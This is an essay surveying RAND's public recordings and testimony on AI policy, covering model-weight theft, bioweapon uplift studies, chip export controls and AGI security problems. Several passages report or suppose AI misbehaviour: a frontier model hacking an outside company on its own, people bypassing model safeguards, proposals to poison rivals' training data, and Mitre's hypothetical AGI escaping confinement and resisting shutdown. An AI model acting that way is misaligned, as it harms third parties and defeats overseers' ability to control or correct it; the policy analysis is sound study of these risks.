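# RAND's recorded events, webinars and podcast episodes on AI policy

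## What RAND records, where it is published and who speaks

RAND is a large American nonprofit research organisation that advises governments, mainly that of the United States, on public policy. It also publishes recordings of its researchers speaking in public webinars, on podcasts, on panels with outside guests and in short videos accompanying testimony to Congress. AI became a regular subject of these recordings in the 2020s, and the speakers mostly argue one of three cases. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and the members of a July 2024 panel on AI security want to keep dangerous AI out of hostile hands. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, in webinars on artificial general intelligence, want governments to prepare for machines that rival people at most intellectual work. Michael Mazarr and the researchers who speak on jobs and bias would look first at how AI affects society.

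The speakers assume listeners know some terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as better ones appear. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, which is why speakers on security worry so much about theft. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute a key driver of AI progress in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and argue that governments could steer AI by governing it, though this would create some new risks to society.

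Export controls are government limits on selling or sending goods or technology abroad. In these recordings, the goods are mainly advanced AI chips. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States has worked since 2022 with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment from China. It later extended the controls to remote cloud computing, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

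### The organisation and its AI centres

RAND started after the Second World War with generous funding from the US Air Force, and government is still its main client. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 ChinaTalk podcast interview, Jordan Schneider put its staff at nearly 2,000 and its annual revenue at over $350 million. The divisions listed on RAND's *Leadership* page reflect its clients, with separate divisions for the Army, the Air Force, homeland security and national security research, one for health, and one for education, employment and infrastructure. Foundations and private donors fund part of the work that government doesn't.

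RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division includes two centres that work on AI. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology combines policy analysis with technical research. Its purpose, according to the RAND staff profile *James Gimbi*, is to help policymakers "prevent, prepare for, and mitigate large-scale catastrophes". The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence studies how advanced AI might change the balance between states. The division also runs a China centre and a forecasting initiative. In describing the division, RAND (2026) lists AI, biotechnology, climate change and great-power rivalry among several "consequential challenges to civilization and global security".

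Researchers in this division treat AI as a possible cause of disaster or as something states compete for. Research on employment belongs to a separate division with different sponsors and habits, and some of the disagreement between RAND's speakers reflects this split between divisions.

### The people

Matheny has run RAND since July 2022. Before that, he led White House policy on technology and national security, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). Schneider adds that Matheny had earlier run the agency that develops advanced technology for US intelligence and had set up Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His doctorate is in applied economics.

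Mitre led the Global and Emerging Risks division until 12 January 2026, when he became RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer (RAND, 2026). He now sets research priorities and directs all of RAND's research in the United States. He came to RAND from the Pentagon, where he advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI and ran the work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Matan Chorev, formerly of the State Department's policy planning staff, took over the division in March 2026. Under Chorev, Sella Nevo directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and Predd directs the AGI centre.

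Jeff Alstott and Lennart Heim also come up often in the recordings. Alstott was the founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy center. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a speaker profile for a conference in Singapore, still used that title, but RAND's current list of the division's centres doesn't include one by that name. Heim has left RAND, after leading the compute team at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and teaching at RAND's graduate school. According to Heim's *About* page, Heim is now an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy who still advises governments and AI companies. A session that introduces Heim as RAND's compute lead, or Mitre as head of the risks division, is out of date on that point.

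Most of these people used to work in the federal government. Matheny and Alstott both served at the National Security Council and the White House science office, Mitre worked at the Defense Department, and Chorev worked at the State Department. There they learned to think about technology in terms of what an adversary could do with it. Their later arguments about chips and stolen models follow naturally from that experience, regardless of who funds the research.

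### The formats

The Policy Lab is the format closest to a lecture. RAND describes these sessions as hour-long webinars where the public hears directly from its researchers, and sends invitations in a monthly e-mail. Of the six past sessions it lists, two concern AI. Mitre and Predd spoke about the geopolitics of AGI, and Mazarr about which strengths of a society will decide who leads in the AI era. The other four sessions covered gun laws, opioids, a possible war over Taiwan and how to get research in front of decisionmakers.

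RAND also ran a special monthly series of Policy Labs called "The Rise of AI", in which researchers explained recent findings on AI in fields including security, the economy and health. In every Policy Lab, someone who worked on a study presents it, often with more candour about its limits than a summary allows. The format doesn't include an opposing speaker, so listeners have to look elsewhere for the case against a finding, sometimes in another Policy Lab.

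After the events, RAND offers a video of Mazarr's session, slides for the one on reaching decisionmakers, and links to the underlying research for several others. The research is usually the better source for a number or a method, but a recording better shows which result the researcher puts first and how a claim changes when they explain it to people outside the field.

*Policy Minded*, which RAND calls its flagship podcast, is a conversation between a host and a RAND researcher. Its feed runs from 2018 to 2026 and holds 292 episodes, but most of them belong to an older show, Policy Currents, whose name survives as that of RAND's newsletter. The episode "Welcome to Policy Minded" is dated 12 May 2025. Before then, most episodes were short weekly digests of three unrelated subjects, so one episode might cover AI in schools, Iran and the opioid trade. The digests roughly summarized what a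 study found, and the newer episodes also leave room to ask how the researcher knows.

In-person panels differ from the other formats because they include speakers from outside RAND. At a February 2020 discussion on the media at RAND's Santa Monica headquarters, RAND leaders spoke alongside media experts, and the July 2024 panel on AI security also included outside speakers. This is useful because guests can object and may know things that RAND's staff don't. But guests speak for themselves, so their claims are not RAND findings and have not gone through RAND's review.

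Testimony videos are the shortest format. In each, a researcher takes a few minutes to summarize the evidence they gave to a congressional committee. The videos are good for learning what the witness wants lawmakers to do but explain little of why, because the data and caveats are in the written testimony.

### The early episodes on AI, and what changed

Events @ RAND, a podcast that released the audio of live events, has three episodes on AI, all from 2018 or earlier. RAND has marked the series inactive. Its last episodes, released in July 2020, come from a 2019 symposium on job prospects for people with criminal records, and the episode before those, from the Santa Monica panel, is about the news media.

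The best documented of them is RAND's *The Collision of AI and Privacy*, released on 20 February 2018. William Welser IV, Rebecca Balebako and Osonde Osoba spend 68 minutes discussing risks to privacy in an age of AI. "Security 2040: The Promise and Perils of AI, 3D Printing, and Speed" is a little shorter. In it, a multidisciplinary team discusses several new technologies that could endanger global security, giving AI and 3D printing equal prominence. RAND's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* is the most general of the three, a panel on AI's role in society, its promise and the concerns it raises.

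RAND billed none of these as a discussion of stolen model weights, engineered pathogens or artificial general intelligence. The privacy episode is about the danger of what companies and governments can do with people's data, which is much closer to the concerns of RAND's current speakers on bias than to those of its security centre. "Security 2040" is closer to the later material because it treats AI as a matter of global security, though only as one trend to watch.

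By 2024, RAND had added catastrophe and national power to its older AI topics. Its weekly podcast carried 28 episodes from March to November that year, and six have AI in the title. They include items on "the risks posed by AI" in March and on "AI security" in May, and an episode in November led with global catastrophic risk. The same run also covered older interests, with items on AI in American classrooms, AI and the manipulation of social media, and why AI projects fail. By the time of the AGI webinar, a research centre was supporting the newer work on catastrophe and national power.

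Two events in 2022 could explain the change. Matheny became RAND's chief executive in July, and *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), RAND's introduction to him, lists preventing technological disaster among his first priorities, along with the competitiveness of democracies and the decline of facts in public life. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and policy institutes in Washington came under pressure to address AI. ChatGPT's release would have raised the number of recordings under any chief executive, but Matheny's priorities, and perhaps RAND's funding, are more likely to explain why so many of them concern weapons, theft and AGI.

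### The donors and the question of influence

RAND thanks the philanthropic supporters of Global and Emerging Risks by name, including Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025; Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All three have spent heavily for years to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. RAND also thanks Longview and Founders Pledge, which advise donors with similar concerns.

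The objection is that people who already believe AI threatens civilisation are paying the division that tells governments how seriously to take that threat. They could shape officials' views without dictating any findings, for example by funding ten studies of stolen models and none of faulty hiring software. Matheny's history strengthens the objection somewhat, because Open Philanthropy had also backed his Georgetown centre in its early years and gave him wide latitude there.

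RAND's general answer is that it is independent. On its page for the old events podcast, it says it works free of political and commercial pressures, which is fair but leaves out philanthropic pressure. Matheny gave a fuller answer in the interview with Schneider, though he was speaking about sponsors in general, not donors worried by AI. Sponsors, he said, "own the question. We own the results." He added that RAND often tells a sponsor that it has asked the wrong question, and changes the sponsor's mind perhaps a third of the time.

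This is a good reply to the charge that donors buy conclusions, though few careful critics would make it. Matheny concedes the more plausible charge, that whoever pays has a large say in what RAND studies, if the sponsor owns the question and keeps it unchanged two times out of three. He also credited foundation money, along with some unusually ambitious government work, for the freest research at RAND. By his account, foundations help to decide where RAND's researchers can follow their curiosity.

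The objection can be overstated. The division also studies pandemics, climate and China, and its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and others with no particular stake in AI. RAND's list gives no sums and does not match donors to centres, so it does not show what share of the AI research the worried donors fund. Matheny named technological disaster as a priority within weeks of taking the job. He also told Schneider that interviewers for some posts on long-term issues ask candidates about compassion towards future generations, a question likely to bring in people who take remote catastrophes seriously whoever pays them. Donors and staff may simply have come together because they already shared the same concerns.

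The number of hours RAND has recorded on stolen weights or AGI is not evidence of how large those dangers are, because funding and hiring both affect that number. The strength of a particular claim about either danger depends on the study behind it.

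## The case for keeping dangerous AI out of hostile hands

### Matheny's testimony

Matheny testified to Senate committees twice in the spring of 2023, and RAND published a short video about each appearance. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), on the testimony of 8 March, he explains why AI is difficult for security officials. Private companies build it, often outside the government's security frameworks, and it advances faster than agencies can reorganise. Most of the people able to assess it work in industry. Intelligence agencies also have few signs by which to tell malicious use from benign use. The harm he discusses is disinformation, and he proposes administrative remedies: more expertise in agencies, common standards and shared procurement rules.

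The argument about weapons comes in the second video, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on Matheny's testimony of 19 April to the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. Matheny says he is kept up at night by the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He thinks a hostile power would most likely get such AI by stealing a model from the United States or building one with American chips and chipmaking equipment. If he is right, the United States can do a lot to reduce the danger by guarding what it already has. He thinks the strongest argument for a pause in AI development is that it would give American labs time to fix their cybersecurity.

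The video lists four jobs for the federal government: attracting foreign talent, setting security requirements for leading labs, controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and funding research that companies neglect. Some of that research would be for offensive use. Matheny calls current models brittle and wants the United States to learn how to slow other countries' progress, for instance by corrupting the data their models learn from.

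Matheny's written testimony is more specific. He asked the Defense Department and its partners to:

- track how AI changes cyber attack and defence, including in the department's own red-team exercises;
- keep strong export controls on leading-edge chips and chipmaking equipment, while licensing harmless uses of chips that can be throttled remotely;
- make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models, with suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters (another word for weights);
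- require cloud providers and AI developers with defence contracts to screen their customers, and require the developers to protect large models from theft;
- collect far more intelligence on AI organisations in adversary states;
- invest in controls built into chips, and in general methods for evaluating an AI system's safety and security before release.

Matheny's 2023 list of proposals ends with a call for research on testing. The method he wanted didn't exist yet, which is useful context for the first tests.

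In the second part of his ChinaTalk interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny explains why he fears biological weapons so much. This part, published six months after it was recorded, is not a RAND production, but neither video gives his reasons. He says COVID-19 killed over a million Americans and did more than $10 trillion of damage, although it killed fewer than one in a hundred of those it infected. Far deadlier pathogens exist, and synthetic biology has made it possible to engineer the traits that make a virus dangerous. He doubts that the country could stop a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people in a year.

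Matheny argues that a government might build a weapon likely to kill its own people. He cites the Soviet programme, where laboratories competed for prestige, promotions and interesting problems until they had an arsenal that made no strategic sense. He believes that such programmes exist today. An accident, a badly advised autocrat or a nationalist insider could set off a disaster that no strategist planned.

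This is a persuasive case against relying on governments to be sensible. But it concerns states, which already employ trained biologists and need a chatbot's advice least. RAND's first experiment on the question covered terrorists and other nonstate groups, so it could not have tested the fear Matheny described to Schneider.

### Guarding the models

RAND addressed theft at a public event in Washington on 18 July 2024. According to the event page, *AI Security* (2024), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, gave the keynote and Mitre moderated. The panellists were Nevo, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Lisa Einstein of CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and Tara Michels of the National Security Agency's AI Security Center.

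AFCEA's *AI Experts Urge Security, Model Protection and Global Cooperation* reports that Einstein, speaking about incentives, compared AI companies to the software firms that for decades rushed products out without thinking about security. She said senior leaders had to make security a top business priority. Nevo argued for concentrating on the weights. He said they are usually easier to secure than the code, so a thief who has reached the weights has probably reached the code as well. Barnhart asked what further institutions the world might need in the long run. AFCEA's report leaves out Danzig's keynote and mentions Michels only as a participant, so readers interested in either will need RAND's video.

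If Einstein is right that companies profit from rushing, advice alone won't make them secure. Matheny's idea of writing security requirements into defence contracts would at least give them a commercial reason to improve their security.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study behind the panel, is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. Nevo led the study and Alstott was a co-author. It focuses on weights because training a model costs far more than running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent for a few hundred words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

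The urgent measures Nevo and his colleagues recommended were mostly ordinary good security, which the leading companies had not yet fully put in place. They advised companies to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to them, prepare for disloyal insiders, and hire outsiders to test their defenses by attacking as a real adversary would. Most of this would take about a year. But for a model that interacts with the internet, the researchers judged protection against the most capable states "currently not feasible", and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy.

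That is a serious gap in Matheny's plan, since China is the rival he has most in mind. By July 2026 there was some progress. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo says RAND has given the government and frontier labs recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by even the most capable states, but he names no site that has followed them.

Besides model weights, adversaries can steal the know-how behind the models, which exists in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain it. The experts consulted for the paper thought that human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, were highly feasible for every class of adversary. The main defence is to let each person know only part of the know-how, and at the highest levels of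 security that means restricting researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help. These restrictions would probably slow a lab's research, but without them a rival might learn how to train a similar model even if the lab kept its weights safe.

### Does AI help people plan a biological attack?

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported RAND's first controlled test in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups in four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless),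 discussed their disagreements and scored it again.

The plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, and those made without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was close to workable, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan such an attack.

RAND's newsletter announcing the result, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), stated that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". That claim is too strong for a comparison of 12 plans. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The experiment could therefore rule out a large improvement from the two models tested, but not a modest one.

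Walsh (2024) made a similar criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adding that the study covered only planning and did not name the models. He pointed out that OpenAI also reported no significant effect in a comparable experiment, but only after a statistical correction that critics disputed.

The people on a team seemed to matter more than the software. Two extra teams without much background in biology or language models finished last and third from last, despite having a model. A third extra team, skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, scored highest at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credit its careful reading of published research, but its plan also skipped the formal review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

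The two commercial chatbots in the test had their safeguards on, which makes them a poor substitute for the stolen model that matters to Matheny's argument. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. One of the chatbots refused many of the detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, so the test measured the developer's safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. Refusals can't explain the whole result, though, because the other chatbot refused less and its users did no better.

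RAND's later work expresses more concern. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user. They mainly dispute the belief that this work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't learn from text, and they think safety tests rely too heavily on that belief. But they had no comparison group, and accurate instructions are weaker evidence than a novice who succeeds by following them.

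By 2026 there was better evidence on the original question. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans when they had a frontier model. Mouton and colleagues had looked for this effect and didn't find it, so their result no longer describes current models. The newer result still concerns plans rather than laboratory work. On laboratory work, Nevo says in the July 2026 interview that models "couldn't really do much" three years earlier, but can now operate remote laboratories without human involvement to make some products of potential concern. He adds that RAND's evaluations show them getting closer to making pathogens on their own.

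RAND's researchers disagree about how close the danger is. In Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August 2026 report on preventing AI-enabled attacks, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That is hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's verdict on models two years older. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as crossing a threshold, since getting correct answers from a model is far from having a finished weapon, unless tacit knowledge matters as little as Brent and McKelvey suppose.

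Guerra's report proposes nine measures to limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. Guerra counts public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that doctors can contain. The report draws on a year of RAND work, including a January workshop described in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026). At the workshop, 22 specialists devised safeguards and looked for ways they might fail.

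Among biological data and specialised tools, Guerra worries most about the material that universities and research institutes publish openly. Closing it off would slow medical research, so Guerra's compromise is tiered access, with the most easily misused data reserved for legitimate scientists. This is a sensible extension of Matheny's case, but it also shows how much the case has had to widen, because guarding labs and chips doesn't stop hostile actors from using a dataset that anyone can download.

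Harm may come from cyberattacks before it comes from biology. Nevo calls cyberattacks the most imminent risk and expects attackers to benefit before defenders catch up. He thinks models that can break into an entire business network without a skilled operator could become widely available within a year. He mentions that a frontier model, acting on its own, had hacked an outside company that same week. In his account, the model was pursuing its goals without any involvement from a thief or hostile state, and export controls and securing model weights would not have prevented the attack.

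### Chip controls after DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million. It then offered a reasoning model, R1, at 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's equivalent. Many people asked what purpose American export controls served if a Chinese firm could do this under them.

Heim answered mostly as a guest on other organisations' podcasts. He discussed export rules on ChinaTalk, in Schneider's *EMERGENCY POD* and *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age*, and DeepSeek on a Just Security podcast. Alstott also appeared on ChinaTalk, in October 2025, but his episode, *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking*, has a broader subject. The detailed defence of chip controls is in Heim's writing.

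In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and Ashley Lin argue that DeepSeek's achievement was less surprising than it looked. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate the requirement falls about 262,000-fold in twelve years, so somebody was bound to match GPT-4 with far less compute. DeepSeek had also bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the export controls began. It said it trained its model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules and that performed about as well as the banned one. Washington took a year to close that loophole. On this account, DeepSeek's success is evidence that the controls were slow and leaky, and the company's founder named the chip embargo as its main problem.

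The objection is that Chinese engineers learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, while costing American firms sales. Lin and Heim reply that American companies also work hard at efficiency, and that a lab short of chips can run fewer experiments. If scarcity produced better AI, they say, poor start-ups would lead the field. They add that controls take years to have an effect because companies keep using the chips they already have.

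These answers deal reasonably well with efficiency but less well with substitution, the worry that China will learn to make its own chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts a February 2025 meeting at which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Lin and Heim also expect Chinese chips to improve, but they claim that controls affect how fast this happens and that the American side will keep advancing too.

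The evidence of 2026 mostly favours Heim on the size of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In January 2025, *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, by Heim and Huang, described American companies already building larger sites, with hundreds of thousands of chips. Yet China is substituting domestic chips for American ones, though from a low base. Huawei's site, which uses the company's own chips, had the power of just 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and more than quadrupled that in fourteen months.

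Forecasts of chip production are similar. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced will fall from roughly 200-fold to a still enormous 100-fold. American policy could close the gap sooner. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

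None of this proves that the controls caused the gap, since Nvidia was ahead before they began. Heim and Huang accept that capable AI will spread whatever governments do, and say that controls buy time. They expect a chip shortage to hamper uses that need huge numbers of chips, such as mass surveillance, more than it affects a single user. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a small group planning an attack could download them without stealing anything or buying a data centre. The chip controls are therefore a reasonable tool for competing with China, but a poor one against the scenario RAND tested, a biological attack by a cult or terrorist cell.

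### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government tried controlling the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

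The legal basis was new because the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

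Those terms are close to what Matheny wanted in 2023, when he asked for reporting and for testing before release. But his April video left out the threat that prompted them, which was that a customer with an ordinary account might be able to misuse Mythos without stealing it or building a copy with smuggled chips. The government's remedy cut off allies along with adversaries, and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Critics of the chip controls had predicted much the same reaction from China.

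## The case for preparing governments for artificial general intelligence

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd want governments to think further ahead than the Commerce Department did when it improvised its controls on Anthropic. RAND began its research on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd concede that AGI's timing, technical form and consequences are uncertain. They still treat it as a "technically credible possibility", because a government that dismissed it would have no ideas ready if AGI emerged.

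The argument is that planning for AGI that never comes wastes some money and staff time, while failing to plan for AGI that does come could leave a president with a few days to choose among bad options. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that security leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an administration's plans.

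The case for planning doesn't depend on AGI being likely, which makes it hard to refute, but it also doesn't show how much preparation is enough. Crisis exercises are an inexpensive precaution. An all-out race with China would be expensive, and a government would need a much better idea of how likely AGI is before starting one.

Mitre made this case to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March 2025. RAND's video of the testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), is the quickest introduction. Policy Minded's *How AGI Could Reshape National Security* (2025), released on 27 August, is an episode of almost 54 minutes about the future of AGI and five security problems it could bring. In the Policy Lab webinar *The Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd (2026) discuss RAND's wider research on the subject. RAND posted the webinar in February 2026,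 but it took place on 20 November 2025, according to ThreatBeat's *The geopolitics of AGI*.

In his written testimony, Mitre calls the pace of AGI's emergence "uncertain and hotly debated" and adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. The video omits both cautions. In both versions he says RAND's work "has revealed" the five problems, which is strong wording for things that might happen. The list is more useful as a checklist, and Mitre suggested the senators use it that way when judging the Pentagon's next defence strategy.

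### A million programmers at once

Mitre opens his video by asking what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of humans, "at the touch of a button". He says this could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, but doesn't explain how.

A workforce of that size could search the software behind power grids, banks and weapons for flaws far faster than today's specialists can, and could also repair them. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as he finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade every owner of the software to install it. So attackers would probably gain more at first, unless the company gave defenders a head start.

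The company would initially make that decision. Officials would have to decide quickly whether to delay the release, who should have early access, how to protect the weights and what to tell Beijing. Without experts of their own to test the model, they would rely on the company's description of it.

Running a million copies of a model takes a great deal of compute, which the phrase about a button leaves out. A thief with the weights but few chips could not run that many, so chip controls would help against this danger.

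### The five problems

Mitre calls a decisive new weapon a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. This advantage might last only until the enemy repaired its systems or built a similar AI, which would tempt the holder to use it early. It would also be limited to cyberspace, so a nuclear power attacked in this way would still have its missiles. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, mentions another possible wonder weapon, a tool that accurately predicts the outcomes of complex scenarios. Mitre said no wonder weapon yet existed.

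National power could also shift without any such weapon. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. The United States could have the best AI labs and still fall behind a rival whose armed forces adopted the technology sooner. AGI could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheaper ones, and how tightly headquarters should control operations. For example, if AI could pick out mobile missile launchers in satellite images, a country that relied on hiding its launchers would lose much of its protection.

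AGI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction by acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and its context to people who couldn't have followed the technical literature alone. Mitre's example is virulent malware, which someone with the right knowledge can build fairly easily because code needs no laboratory. Turning knowledge into a weapon is harder for biological weapons, and RAND's researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced that difficulty. Mitre expects AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to make it even easier for non-experts to build weapons.

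An AI system might also start acting on its own. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of the computer system confining it and operates across the internet. Even if it weren't hostile, it could be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its designers didn't intend, and harm people as a side effect. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because that would stop it from pursuing its objective.

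Finally, the race could start a war before anyone had built AGI, because governments act on beliefs about a rival's progress that may be wrong. If Chinese leaders mistakenly concluded that an American lab was weeks from a wonder weapon, sabotaging the lab might look safer to them than waiting, and Washington would then have to respond to the attack. Mitre compares the danger to the miscalculations that people feared during the Cold War.

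### Why easing one problem can worsen another

Mitre stressed in his June talk that progress on one of these problems can undermine progress on another. Speeding up American labs, for example, might stop China from getting a wonder weapon first, but it would also give the labs less time to check that their systems stay under control and give Chinese leaders more reason to panic. Strict limits on access to powerful models would keep them from terrorists but slow the wide adoption that national power may depend on. Joint safety research with China could calm the race but also help China's programme.

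Mitre's own advice runs into the same difficulty, because Beijing would find it hard to distinguish a search for a wonder weapon from an attempt to build one. In the video he gives the government three jobs. It should make sure that its security officials understand the technology, because private companies are developing it. It should look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and let operators experiment with them. It should also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead.

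RAND rehearses possible crises in its Day After AGI exercises. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that participants face an acute national or economic security crisis that also hints at where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of these simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Players may discover that nobody in the room knows which agency has the power to act, but they can't learn how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose the scenario.

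### The view from Europe

*Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* (Shamir, Negele and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that European governments lack the lead in AI that American planners worry about losing. RAND Europe and its partners held the webinar on 21 January and posted it in February.

The webinar is based on a review of about 300 sources. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its models trail the best by 6 to 12 months. The EU's AI Office has €46 million in funding, compared with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* (2026).

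In December 2025, Negele and colleagues feared that Europe would have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. Six months later, the American controls on Anthropic cut off European users, which supports their warning about dependence.

Negele and colleagues mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission request a report setting out an AGI preparedness plan, with the authority of Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and present it to the European Council. The plan should cover how Europe can profit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and support international stability. They want it within six months. A report is a modest response to a technology they think could arrive by 2030, but they find European policy fragmented, and a report with the president's backing might help unify it.

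### Racing, cooperating or riding it out

The people RAND publishes on AGI disagree about what governments should do beyond planning. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Mitre and Predd helped edit, collects work by outside scholars and RAND researchers. In it, Sarah Kreps argues for faster development, while Miles Brundage opposes unbridled racing. Other contributors doubt that traditional arms control would work for AGI and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

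*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to explain why two countries might race to develop AGI even though both would be better off going slowly. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives one payoff, and the other receives the value of adopting AGI later. Both countries' choices affect who is likely to win, and accelerated development produces a riskier AGI.

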